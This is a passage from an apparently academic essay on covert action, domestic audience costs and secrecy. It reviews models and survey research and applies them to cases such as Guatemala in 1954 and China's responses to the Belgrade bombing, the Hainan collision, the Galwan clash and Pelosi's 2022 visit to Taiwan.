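Even if a leader keeps every document secret, people can guess who was responsible. If a government that Washington disliked suddenly falls, observers will suspect Washington. Joseph and Malis build their model around this suspicion.

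In the model, some leaders are scrupulous and never use covert action, while others use it when its drawbacks are small enough. The audience does not know which kind of leader it has. It initially believes the leader is probably scrupulous, and it punishes the leader if it later puts that probability below 50 percent. The crucial variable is transparency, the chance of detection.

Suppose, for illustration, that the public thinks a leader 60 per cent likely to be scrupulous. A hostile foreign government has a 20 per cent chance of falling on its own and an 80 per cent chance if the CIA works against it. A scrupulous leader never sends the CIA, and an unscrupulous one does so half the time. The government falls, and no evidence of a covert operation appears. If such evidence would have come out only one time in ten, the public's belief that the leader is scrupulous drops to about 39 per cent,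 and it punishes the leader on suspicion alone. If evidence would have come out three times in four, its absence offsets the suspicion raised by the government's fall, and the belief stays at 60 per cent.

Very good secrecy therefore creates a problem of its own. Leaders can avoid it with a cover story, which in the model is a public measure that the leader privately expects to achieve nothing but that gives the public an innocent explanation. The cover story works only because the public cannot tell whether the leader believes in the measure. In the model, leaders do not act covertly when exposure is very likely. When exposure is moderately likely, they sometimes act covertly, without a cover story. When exposure is unlikely, they act covertly and sometimes add a cover story.

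The main example is Guatemala, where in August 1953 Eisenhower authorised a CIA operation that trained and armed 480 Guatemalans to overthrow President Jacobo Arbenz. Arbenz resigned in June 1954. Joseph and Malis argue that some of the open American pressure on him was too ineffective to be worthwhile except as a cover story, that officials pointed to it when they denied involvement, and that observers at the time believed them. They see the same pattern in Cuba. Eisenhower abolished Cuba's sugar quota in December 1960 and broke off diplomatic relations the next month, while the CIA was organising Cuban exiles and its analysts thought economic pressure would not bring Castro down.

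They chose Guatemala because it fitted the model, so the case shows that the mechanism can operate but not how often it does. The model also assumes an audience that cares a lot about means, and Myrick's respondents cared more about ends. That assumption fits Congress, or Latin American governments that feared they might be next, better than it fits American voters. Cover stories can also harm other countries, which can suffer real sanctions whose main purpose is to mislead someone else's public.

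### When opponents in Congress know

Nixon bombed Cambodia for over a year without an open debate that might have restrained him. The oversight laws were supposed to let Congress restrain operations that were kept secret from the public, and on several occasions it has done so. The Ford administration told congressional committees in 1975, under the Hughes–Ryan Amendment, that the CIA was arming factions in Angola's civil war. The press found out too, and in December the Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off the money. American newspapers reported in 1983 that the CIA had dropped a plan to overthrow Suriname's military ruler after members of the intelligence committees objected. Suriname is stronger evidence that oversight can work in secret, because the objectors stopped the operation without any help from the public.

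Smith (2019), in *Secret but Constrained*, studied many operations and concluded that opposition from political elites restrains covert action, most of all when the other party controls Congress. Scholars had already found that such opposition makes democracies less ready to use open force, but many had assumed that presidents could turn to covert operations instead, because secrecy keeps Congress from learning enough to object. Smith also concluded that the effect depended heavily on the oversight reforms of the mid-1970s, as one would expect if the restraint works through what legislators know. However, this is a pattern in historical data, and the reforms coincided with Watergate, the defeat in Vietnam and a general loss of confidence in the CIA, any of which could have made presidents more careful. A study of known operations also misses any that remain secret.

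If Smith is right, a president who hides an operation from the public still faces political constraints as long as opponents with some power over funding know about it. He is freer when he can keep them uninformed, as Reagan did over Iran, or when the law has him notify people who ask fewer questions, as the 2018 act may have done for cyber operations. I expect restraint to weaken most in cyber operations, though they are too recent and too secret for anyone to have measured this.

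An autocrat usually has no such check to evade. On 1 March 2014 Vladimir Putin asked the upper house of Russia's parliament for permission to use troops in Ukraine, and it agreed unanimously the same day. But he denied for years that Russian soldiers were fighting in the east of the country, and in May 2015 he made the deaths of soldiers in peacetime special operations a state secret. He cannot have been worried about parliament. He was more likely worried about foreign governments that were considering sanctions, and about the families of the dead. When Lev Shlosberg, a member of the regional assembly in Pskov, published reports in August 2014 about the secret funerals of local paratroopers, unknown men beat him unconscious. The assembly expelled him the following year.

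## Audience costs and a simple model of secrecy, 1994–2015

Nitze feared that an informed American public would push its president into a wider war. In the 1990s political scientists became interested in how a leader might benefit from such a public. If voters punish leaders who back down, an enemy has some reason to believe that a leader will carry out a public threat.

### Threats that bind

The political scientist James Fearon turned this idea into a mathematical model. In Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, two leaders confront each other, and each can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Neither knows how willing the other is to fight, and their claims are weak evidence because a leader who would never fight can easily say otherwise. But the confrontation is public, and a leader who backs down suffers an audience cost that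 grows the longer the confrontation lasts. Bluffers do best to back down early, when that cost is still small, so a leader who stays in reveals something about his willingness to fight.

Audience costs can also trap a leader. Suppose that war would cost him 10, that conceding at once would cost him 6, and that each week of public threats adds 1 to the cost of conceding. He would rather concede than fight at first, but after the fourth week he would rather fight, although he values the disputed territory no more than before. If his opponent notices in time, the opponent gives way. If both leaders pass this point before either notices, they go to war.

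Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and gave democracies as his example. (Autocrats can face angry publics too, as nationalist protests in China have shown.)

Fearon assumed that audiences punish leaders who back down. Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) tested this with survey experiments. In the main one, roughly 1,100 American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out from the start, and others that he threatened to push the invaders out but did nothing when the invasion continued. In both versions the United States did not fight and the invader won, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

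The penalty appeared in many versions of the story and was larger when the president had gone further before backing down, for instance by using some force. It was especially clear among politically active people. Many who disapproved said the president had been inconsistent, had damaged the country's credibility or was incompetent.

Two later papers questioned what the 16 points measure. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argued that experiments of this kind combine two penalties, one for threatening force and one for failing to follow through. A respondent who hates war may disapprove of the threat and be relieved by the retreat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had not compared the political cost of backing down with that of going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by retreating and 25 by fighting has no political incentive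 to carry out his threat. Their two large survey experiments measured approval after every outcome, including war.

### Private dealings

Leaders often keep quiet even when public threats might be useful. Baum's *Going Private* (2004) gives two reasons. Public attention makes a bad outcome more damaging for the leader. The public's reaction to an appeal is also hard to predict, so an appeal meant to show resolve may show an enemy that the country is divided. Baum examined American behaviour in all international crises from 1946 to 1994. He found that when American security interests were modest, presidents were less likely to speak publicly about a potential adversary, unless they were quite confident of winning a fight.

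Confidence in victory affected how much presidents said about a crisis, as one would expect if they feared being held to account for failure. A tendency to say less about less important crises would not explain this effect. Baum's evidence concerns speeches, though, and a president who avoids speaking about a crisis has not necessarily hidden anything.

Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) showed how secrecy could help both sides. In his model, the leader who makes a threat and the leader who receives it both have domestic audiences. A public threat is more credible than a private one because it binds the leader who makes it, but it is also harder to yield to because giving in is more humiliating.

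Suppose that war would cost the second leader 10, and that giving in would cost him 3 in private and 7 in public. He gives in to a public threat only if he thinks the chance of war is above 70 per cent, but to a private one if he thinks it is above 30 per cent. A private threat he thinks 40 per cent likely to be carried out therefore works as well on him as a public threat he thinks 80 per cent likely. These figures are invented, but Kurizaki similarly concludes that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

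His historical example is the Alaska boundary dispute. In 1903 the United States and Britain, which still handled Canada's foreign relations, sent the dispute to a tribunal. Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that he would impose the American line by force if the tribunal failed to agree. The British judge sided with the Americans on most points. Canadians were furious, but the British government could describe the loss as a legal ruling. It could hardly have done so if Roosevelt had made his threat in a speech.

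A covert attack resembles a private threat, since the target's leaders may know who is behind it while their public does not. But an attack, unlike a threat, may leave bodies and wreckage, and the families of the dead will ask questions. Kurizaki's model explains why a leader might quietly give in to a demand, but it does not by itself show that he would not retaliate after an attack.

*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports a survey experiment that gives each side some support. Americans who judged imaginary crises thought a country more likely to stand firm if it had made a threat, whether public or private. Public threats had a slightly larger effect.

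### The search for leaders who paid

In surveys, people say they would punish a leader for an empty threat. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 for cases in which the public had done so. They picked several that audience cost theory should have explained easily, because the threat was clear or domestic politics seemed favorable to the theory. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it, which would have been the clearest evidence for the theory.

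Their first reason is that leaders usually leave themselves a way out, by warning of unspecified "grave consequences" or saying they will respond at a time and place of their choosing. Leaders who retreat can also plead changed circumstances, as the Reagan administration did when it dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. The second reason is that voters care more about whether a policy is wise than whether it matches an earlier speech. Barack Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013 fits this. He had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, but after the Syrian government used them, he called off the planned strikes. Commentators attacked him, but polls showed that most Americans had not wanted the strikes.

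During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when British and French forces met on the upper Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising letters to France. Scholars have treated this as a leader tying his own hands, but Snyder and Borghard conclude that hawkish opinion produced the commitment, so a penalty for breaking it explains little. The British public was incensed as soon as it heard of the French advance, and members of the cabinet were pressing Salisbury to stand firm before he published anything.

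The historian Trachtenberg (2012) studied about a dozen crises between great powers that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He pointed out that audience costs can work only if the adversary understands that the democratic leader would find it hard to back down. He found hardly any sign that this calculation had mattered.

Defenders of the theory explained the lack of cases by arguing that leaders who fear punishment avoid making threats they might not keep, so the penalty could be powerful and still rarely be seen. Snyder and Borghard thought this went too far. They replied that audience costs are supposed to work because a leader takes a risk, and that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, with consequences that anyone can observe. Their second point is stronger, because even if the penalty deterred nearly every bluff, leaders should still be punished for the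 few that were called.

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev replied to Trachtenberg that the theory makes no claim about which kinds of government can generate audience costs, so evidence about democracies could not refute it. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the theory became famous for Fearon's own suggestion that democracies would have an advantage in generating them.

More recent studies support parts of the theory. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimated audience costs for each country from the record of disputes. They concluded that higher costs make a state more willing to start disputes but discourage others from challenging it, and that on balance higher costs would lead to more peace. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, an experiment on 1,404 Americans, found that people in a threatened country recognise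 that a foreign leader would face audience costs for backing down, whether the leader is a democrat or a dictator. That weakens the objection that adversaries cannot see the costs, but Snyder and Borghard's objection was about authoritarian rulers in real crises, who may reason differently from survey respondents.

### An unanswered blow

Most of this evidence concerns leaders who fail to carry out their own threats. A leader whose country has suffered a covert attack may have made no threat, and the question is usually whether the public will punish him for not responding.

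Fearon distinguished the loss from conceding whatever is at stake, which is the same whenever a leader concedes, from the costs that build up during the crisis, which include audience costs. The loss from leaving an attack unanswered is mostly of the first kind. Thomas Schelling, a founder of the theory of deterrence, gave the example of teenagers who race their cars at each other. A boy who publicly declines to play chicken "has just played", and he loses face without ever having made a threat.

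Tomz's experiment does not measure this. The United States was not attacked in the scenario, and the president did not intervene in either version, so comparing the two cancels out any penalty for inaction that they share. Respondents' disapproval of the president who stayed out from the start comes a little closer, but they were judging a failure to defend another country.

Snyder and Borghard's criticism of audience costs gives some support to the idea that publics punish inaction. They found plenty of evidence that people care about national honour, regardless of whether the leader has made a threat. If so, the public could punish a leader for ignoring an attack even though it would do little to punish him for an empty threat. However, their cases are mostly open confrontations in which everyone knew who the opponent was.

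The Iran hostage crisis shows how hard it is to measure public punishment of a leader. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and the Iranian government backed them, so both the attack and those responsible were publicly known. Jimmy Carter's approval rose by more than 20 points in the following weeks, then sank as the months passed and a rescue attempt failed. He lost the election a year later. Snyder and Borghard count this as a crisis in which the public punished a leader, but voters could have punished him for the captivity itself, the botched rescue or inflation. The initial rise also suggests that leaders may have weeks or months before inaction begins to hurt them politically.

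Some work defines audience costs more broadly than the penalty for breaking a threat. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, for example, define them as the penalty leaders face for backing down before an opponent. Evidence of these broader costs is more relevant to unanswered attacks, but less useful for explaining why people object.

### A toy model of secrecy

A simple model shows when hiding an attack could change the response. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A leader whose country has suffered an attack retaliates if

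B + qD > C

Here B is what the leader gains from retaliating regardless of public opinion, such as deterring the next attack. q is the chance that the public knows of the attack and blames the attacker, and D is the political damage the leader would then suffer by doing nothing. C is the harm from the escalation that retaliation would risk. Secrecy works by lowering q, which the first two links in the chain of public pressure determine. The last two links determine D.

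Rearranging the formula gives a threshold. The leader retaliates when q is above (C − B) / D.

| B | D | C | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 10 | Retaliates if q is above 0.5 |
| 11 | 8 | 10 | Retaliates whatever q is |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | Never retaliates |
| 9 | 8 | 10 | Retaliates if q is above 0.125 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | Retaliates if q is above 0.875 |

A leader with B at 11 wants to retaliate for his own reasons, so hiding the attack from his public doesn't change his decision. If B is 6 and D is 2, even a fully informed public adds too little pressure to outweigh the danger. Truman's refusal to widen the Korean War after he dismissed MacArthur suggests that he may have been in this position, despite Nitze's fears. Secrecy can change the outcome only when the leader would rather not retaliate but expects enough public pressure to force him to.

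How well the attacker has to hide its role depends on where the leader stands within this range. With B at 9, he is nearly willing to retaliate anyway, and a one-in-eight chance of public blame is enough to make him do it, so only very good concealment will stop him. With B at 3, he is reluctant, and a little doubt about who did it may stop him. A denial that few people believe might lower q from 0.9 to 0.8, which would restrain the second leader but not the first.

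Political conditions in the target state also affect q. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs need a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn how its leader's foreign policy has gone. Baum and Potter (2013), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, add that democracies also differ from one another, partly because electoral rules affect the number of major parties. An attacker could expect the same operation to stay hidden longer in some democracies than in others.

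A leader who has publicly promised to answer any attack incurs an audience cost A on top of D if he does not retaliate and people find out that the attack happened and who was behind it. He then retaliates if B + q(D + A) > C. The leader in the table who never retaliates, with B at 6 and D at 2, would retaliate when q is above 0.8 if he also had an A of 3. Audience costs can therefore make secrecy useful where it would otherwise have been irrelevant.

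D can also be negative, because some publics would punish a leader for fighting. With B at 11, C at 10 and D at −4, the leader retaliates only if q is below 0.25. An informed public would have held him back, so hiding the attack makes retaliation more likely.

The model treats retaliation as a single act, but real leaders can also retaliate in secret. That may lower C, since the original attacker's public does not hear of it either. If it lowers C from 10 to 5, a leader with B at 6 retaliates even if q is zero. A covert attack might then lead to a covert reply where an open attack would have led to missile strikes, and anyone counting only public reprisals would mistake the covert reply for restraint.

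Another weakness is that secrecy may change B or C as well as q. A hidden attack does less harm to the target's reputation abroad, so the leader has less to gain from answering it. Secrecy may also signal that the attacker's aims are limited. Either effect could produce restraint without any public pressure, so restraint after a covert attack does not show that D was large.

The larger D is, the more often secrecy can restrain leaders by keeping the public uninformed. If C is 10 and D is 8, secrecy that lowers q from 1 to 0 restrains every leader whose B lies between 2 and 10. Real secrecy lowers q by less. In the earlier illustration of the four links, it cut the chance that the public learned of an attack and blamed the right state from 0.81 to 0.27, which would restrain leaders whose B lies between about 3.5 and 7.8. If D is only 2, that range shrinks to between about 8.4 and 9.5, and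 most leaders will do the same thing whether or not their publics know.

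## Nationalist publics in autocracies: China since 1999

Chinese leaders cannot lose an election, but they may still suffer political damage if they leave an attack unanswered. Without that risk, an attacker would gain nothing by keeping the Chinese public uninformed. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often tells foreign governments that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise. That claim is convenient for a government that wants concessions, but it could still be true.

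### Who can punish an autocrat

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats have a domestic audience made up of officials and military officers rather than citizens. These insiders can punish a leader if they can conspire without his police finding out and expect to keep their jobs after he falls. Khrushchev was vulnerable on both counts. He did not control the KGB, which cooperated with the plotters, and nearly all the top officials kept their posts after they removed him. Kim Il Sung of North Korea was much safer because he purged rivals at will and gave high office to relatives who would have fallen with him.

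Weeks tested this by looking at how often the challenged state responded with military action in disputes between 1946 and 1999. She estimated the chance at about 27 per cent when the challenger was a stable democracy or a single-party state, and about 48 per cent when one man ruled the challenger without checks. Threats from single-party states therefore seem about as credible as threats from democracies. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in 2012 that few of the disputes in this dataset contain an explicit threat. If so, the response rates are weak evidence about credibility.

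Political insiders are a problem for the idea that secrecy works by keeping publics out. Members of China's Politburo can learn of an attack that no newspaper mentions, and Weeks pointed out that even without a free press, a leader would struggle to hide a retreat from such people. If a Chinese leader fears his colleagues more than the public, keeping an attack out of the news gives him little protection. Xi Jinping may fear his colleagues less than his predecessors did, since he abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has removed many senior generals. By Weeks's reasoning, this weakens any audience that could punish him for backing down.

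Jessica Chen Weiss thinks ordinary citizens matter too, because they can protest. ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, a summary of her book, explains that nationalist protests are politically damaging to suppress and may turn against the government. When Beijing lets crowds gather outside a foreign embassy, it shows resolve by taking that risk and making it harder to concede later. When it keeps them off the streets, it shows the foreign government that it will accept political damage at home to reach a settlement. In Weiss's account, unlike Weeks's, hiding an attack from the public could therefore matter a great deal.

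Wallace and Weiss studied 377 anti-Japanese protests across 208 of China's 287 cities and argued that the pattern depends on how ready citizens are to mobilise and how much local officials fear instability, not simply on orders from Beijing.

Foreign observers take the signal seriously but do not always respond as Beijing would like. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports a survey, completed in early 2024, that asked experts across the Indo-Pacific about an imagined crisis between China and their own country. After reading that Beijing had issued a public threat, encouraged online outrage and permitted street demonstrations, the experts thought China was more likely to use force and less likely to back down. But their policy preferences generally shifted against Beijing's interests.

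### Belgrade and Hainan

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington admitted responsibility but said it had misidentified the building because of faulty maps. Few people in China believed this. Tens of thousands protested in Beijing and other cities, some arriving on buses their universities had provided. They threw stones at the American embassy, trapping the ambassador inside for days, and set fire to the American consul's residence in Chengdu. State media did not report President Bill Clinton's apologies until 11 May.

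Hu Jintao, then vice-president, appeared on television on 9 May to support lawful protest and warn against disorder. The tenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre was less than four weeks away, and the government had reason to worry about student protests. It suspended military contacts and human rights talks with the United States, and the protests ended within days. By December the United States had agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy building and $4.5 million to the victims, and China had agreed to pay about $2.9 million for damage to American property. The two countries had also signed the trade agreement that cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization.

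The Chinese public knew about the bombing, blamed the United States and was furious, yet China's leaders used no force. Its military could have done little to the United States in 1999, though, so the leaders might have held back no matter how much the public wanted revenge.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane off Hainan, and the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China detained its crew of 24 for eleven days. This time the authorities did not let students demonstrate, although internet users were calling for a tough response. The American ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing, without accepting blame for the collision. Chinese officials translated "very sorry" into words closer to an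 apology and released the crew.

Weiss's argument fits the contrast well. Beijing allowed protests when it wanted to display outrage and stopped them when it wanted a settlement with a new American president. Officials may also have concluded from 1999 that protests were too dangerous to use again so soon. In either case, they could compromise even though the whole country knew an American plane had been involved in the pilot's death, so they did not need American secrecy.

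### The Galwan clash

On 15 June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, on their disputed Himalayan border. India announced the next day that 20 of its soldiers had died. The Chinese army accused India of starting the fight and said there had been casualties, but gave no number. Hu Xijin, editor of the state-owned tabloid *Global Times*, wrote within days that, as he understood it, Beijing did not want people in the two countries to compare their losses and become angrier. Hu did not speak for the government, but his explanation resembles the one Nitze gave about Korea decades after the fact.

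Chinese people knew about the clash and whom their government blamed for it, but not how many Chinese soldiers had died. Eight months later, on 19 February 2021, the army named four dead soldiers and an injured commander and honoured them as heroes. Foreign estimates of the Chinese death toll are higher. Police detained Qiu Ziming, a blogger with more than two million followers who had questioned the official account, and a court later sentenced him to eight months in prison.

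The disclosure is a useful test of the claim about publics because the leaders had known about the deaths all along and the public had not. Many people mourned the soldiers online and expressed fury at India, but China did not resume fighting, and an agreement that month to pull troops back from a nearby lake survived. This suggests that public anger alone did not move the leadership, although Beijing had waited for tension to fall before releasing the news and presented it as a tribute.

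Indians learned of their country's losses almost at once. Protesters burned Chinese goods, and opposition politicians demanded an explanation from Prime Minister Narendra Modi. On 19 June Modi told party leaders that nobody had intruded into Indian territory, which was hard to reconcile with his foreign ministry's account of the clash. His government banned 59 Chinese apps ten days later, and in late August Indian troops occupied heights overlooking Chinese positions. India avoided a larger battle, although its people knew how many soldiers had died and who had killed them. Modi's statement also shows that a democratic leader can try to weaken the case for revenge after the deaths are public.

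### Pelosi's visit to Taiwan

Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, flew to Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China claims the island, and Xi had warned President Joe Biden five days earlier that those who play with fire would perish by it. Hu Xijin suggested that Chinese aircraft could fire warning shots if American fighters escorted her, and shoot planes down if that failed. More than 700,000 people around the world were following her plane on one tracking website when it landed. Weibo, a Chinese social media service, broke down for a time under the traffic.

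China did not try to stop the plane. Many Weibo users wrote that they felt let down, and censors deleted some of the complaints. The next day a foreign ministry spokeswoman described the Chinese people as rational patriots who would have confidence in their government.

China's armed forces began large exercises around Taiwan on 4 August. By Taiwan's count they fired eleven ballistic missiles that day, some of which passed over the island. State media had announced the exercises on the night Pelosi arrived, so officials must have planned them before users voiced their disappointment, though they may have expected a public reaction and planned for it. Their restraint towards the plane is easier to explain, because shooting at it would have risked war with the United States, and online anger did not justify that risk.

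Unlike a covert attack, the main event in all four cases was public. The cases show how much public pressure Chinese leaders can withstand when their people know about the event.

### Does popular anger move Beijing?

Chubb (2021), in *Chinese Nationalism and the "Gray Zone"*, examined nine cases in which China asserted its maritime claims by coercion short of armed conflict. He required evidence that leaders were less inclined to act than the public was, because leaders may have wanted a policy that pleases nationalists anyway. Popular nationalism plausibly contributed in three cases: fishing disputes with Indonesia from 2010 to 2016, the 2012 confrontation with the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal, and the dispute that began in 2012 when Japan bought islands that China also claims. Even in these cases, Chubb found it unclear whether China would otherwise have acted differently. Surges of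 public feeling mostly came after the government had acted.

Some specialists still think that the 2012 protests against Japan helped push Beijing towards a tougher policy. China's leaders make these decisions in almost complete secrecy, so neither side of the debate can quote an insider like Nitze. Chubb's cases also concern a state pressing its own claims, and a leader who has just lost people or an important installation may face stronger demands.

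In October 2015 the American destroyer *Lassen* sailed near Chinese-occupied islands in the South China Sea. Chinese media reported the patrol widely and foreign media reported the anger of Chinese internet users, but Chubb, in *Why Was China's Response to U.S. South China Sea Patrols So Mild?*, describes the authorities as "evidently unmoved". Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, looked at three decades of crises and argued that China tends to back down when it risks a major conflict, while keeping up heavy rhetoric. The rhetoric may help make the retreat acceptable at home.

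### Experiments on Chinese citizens

*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment in which Chinese respondents read about a hypothetical conflict with Japan where their leaders made concessions. Some also read that the government had used one of five strategies to defend its decision, and the researchers compared their approval with that of a baseline group. Approval rose when leaders promised economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's peaceful identity, said conflict would harm China's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. It did not rise when they backed down after an American military threat. Quek and Johnston conclude that such a threat may make the public more hostile and prevent de-escalation.

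For someone considering a covert attack on China, the last result may be the most useful. Chinese leaders could find excuses for not answering an unexplained explosion, but an attacker who claimed it and warned China not to retaliate would remove most of those excuses. The experiment does not test this directly, since its respondents read about a crisis rather than an attack.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two experiments on how Chinese citizens rate their government's handling of territorial and maritime disputes. One used an imaginary scenario, and the other reminded some respondents of selected recent events. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, which resembles the audience cost that Tomz found among Americans. But they approved of vague tough talk even when nothing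 followed it. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by promising future success, or when it recalled injustices that China had suffered at foreign hands.

A Chinese leader can therefore sound tough after an attack without committing himself, as long as he does not say exactly what he will do. This makes it easier to leave the attack unanswered, so the attacker's secrecy matters less. Vague threats may work less well when people expect something specific, as the disappointment over Pelosi's flight suggests.

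Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, added two more survey experiments and a comparison based on real American naval patrols in the South China Sea. Leaders who drew attention to a foreign provocation, whether real, exaggerated, remembered or hypothetical, faced greater disapproval if they then failed to act. The result is evidence against the idea that a foreign insult automatically makes people rally behind their government. It also gives a leader who does not want to retaliate a good reason to say nothing about an attack, which is easier if the attacker stays silent too.

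Citizens also want to retaliate against openly hostile acts that fall well short of violence. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three experiments in China in which American trade barriers reduced support for trade and made people want to retaliate against the United States specifically. Support for technology cooperation also fell.

These experiments measure how much people would disapprove of inaction if they had the facts. None of them varied whether respondents knew who was responsible for an attack, so they don't show how much of that disapproval would remain if people didn't know.

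### Is Chinese nationalism rising?

Growing nationalism should make it harder each year for China's leaders to let an attack pass. The Beijing Area Study, which surveyed residents of the capital between 1998 and 2015, does not support the common belief that nationalism is growing. ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* claimed in its headline that young people were becoming less nationalistic. But the study covered only Beijing and ended before relations with the United States became much worse.

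Weiss used five surveys of citizens, internet users and elites and found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish. Younger people were perhaps no more nationalistic in identity than their elders, but they may have been more hawkish about policy, and internet users and elites were more hawkish still. This resolves some of the disagreement, because pride in being Chinese is different from support for using force. Green-Riley (2024) also argues that Western observers rely too much on nationalism, and too little on social values, to judge what Chinese people want from foreign policy.

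Chinese respondents in more recent polling are less warlike than online comment might suggest. The Carter Center and Emory University published a survey in 2025 in which about 55 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed that China should not use force to settle the Taiwan question under any circumstances, and about a quarter disagreed. That question concerns starting a war, and some of the same people might want revenge if China were attacked.

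Public support for force at the moment of an attack matters more to a leader than the trend over twenty years. *Harnessing the Masses*, a Yale dissertation, found that nationalist feeling reduced imports and investment from Japan after the 2012 island dispute, so popular anger can have economic effects even without a change in policy. It also found that citizens weigh the costs of a conflict, and that support for a hard line can shrink enough to give leaders a reason to back down.

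### Answers under censorship

People who live under censorship may not tell a survey company what they think. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024) found that more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support was only 50 to 70 per cent in list experiments, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

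Randomised experiments are partly protected against this problem, because if everyone inflates their approval by the same amount, the difference between two groups is still correct. But a frightened respondent may give the government the highest rating whether it stood firm or backed down, in which case the experiment understates how much people dislike retreat. Weiss and Dafoe discuss in their appendix whether self-censorship weakened the effects they measured.

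Self-censorship could also have the opposite effect, making the public look more hawkish than it is. A patriotic answer is safe in China, so people who privately prefer compromise may claim to want force. Nobody can reliably tell how the two distortions balance.

A larger limitation is that the researcher gives every respondent the information, whereas after a real attack Chinese people would learn only what the censors failed to stop or the government chose to release. Surveys also record disapproval, which leaders may be able to ignore, and cannot show how many people would protest or whether a rival would use their anger. They are much more useful for comparing different kinds of news or official explanations than for predicting what a government would do.

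### Does censorship replace secrecy?

A government that controls the news might make an attacker's secrecy unnecessary. Beijing hid its losses at Galwan for eight months without help from India, which would have gained from publishing a high Chinese death toll. Such a government can also influence whom people blame. Wang and Hsu, in *The enemy behind the scenes*, surveyed the same people twice, beginning at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and found signs that propaganda about American involvement changed Chinese views of the war. Their evidence is observational, but it suggests that China's leaders could steer anger over an attack away from the culprit, with or without blaming someone else.

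Fear of unrest supports the opposite conclusion. A party that came to power partly through nationalist protest knows that crowds can turn on a government that looks weak. It may also be unable to rely on propaganda to calm them. *Twisted Tongue* (2025), which draws on a survey experiment from December 2022, when Beijing abruptly abandoned its strict Covid policy, argues that gentler propaganda can become less persuasive when officials have to contradict themselves. A leader who promised to punish an attack and then asked for patience might have the same problem. If censorship and propaganda are unreliable, he has a greater need for the attacker not to boast about the attack.

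Both arguments can be right, because censorship works much better on some events than on others. Censors can probably keep an explosion at a closed site out of the news if no one claims it. An announcement by a foreign president would be much harder to suppress, because it would reach China through foreign media, private messages and people who use software to get around the internet controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Chinese public learns who was responsible one time in ten if the attacker stays silent and nine times in ten if the attacker announces it. Silence then lowers q, the chance of public blame in the toy model, by 0.8. In a country where reporters and legislators would uncover half of all unclaimed attacks, silence lowers q by only 0.4.

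Whether this makes silence more valuable against China depends on D, the political damage of doing nothing. Silence restrains leaders whose own gain from retaliating, B, lies in a range whose width is D times the fall in q. If D is 8 in the democracy and 2 in China, the range is 3.2 wide in the democracy and 1.6 in China. If D is 8 in both, the range in China is 6.4 wide, twice that in the democracy. The four Chinese cases suggest that D was rarely large enough to make leaders use force, although none involved a deliberate attack on Chinese soil.

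An attacker who only wanted to keep the Chinese public quiet would therefore have little need to hide its role from Chinese investigators, because censors could suppress the investigators' findings. It would mainly need to avoid publicly claiming the attack. Fooling investigators would matter more if Weeks is right that the audience leaders have to fear is inside the regime.

The attacker would also be relying on Beijing still wanting to keep the attack quiet. A leadership that wanted to retaliate could publish the evidence, as Khrushchev did with the U-2, then organise public outrage and cite it as a reason for acting.

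## Attacks and failures in prestige technology programmes, 1957–2025

None of the four Chinese cases involved an attack on something the government had taught its people to be proud of. Iran's government did teach its people to be proud of its nuclear programme. In April 2006 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that Iran had enriched uranium, at a televised ceremony where dancers held up vials said to contain it. The government made the anniversary National Nuclear Technology Day, and in 2007 it issued a banknote with an atom on it. A prestige programme is a technology project that a government has presented to its people as proof of national standing. If publics ever force leaders to retaliate, they are likely to do so after an attack on a prestige programme.

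### How a technology comes to carry national standing

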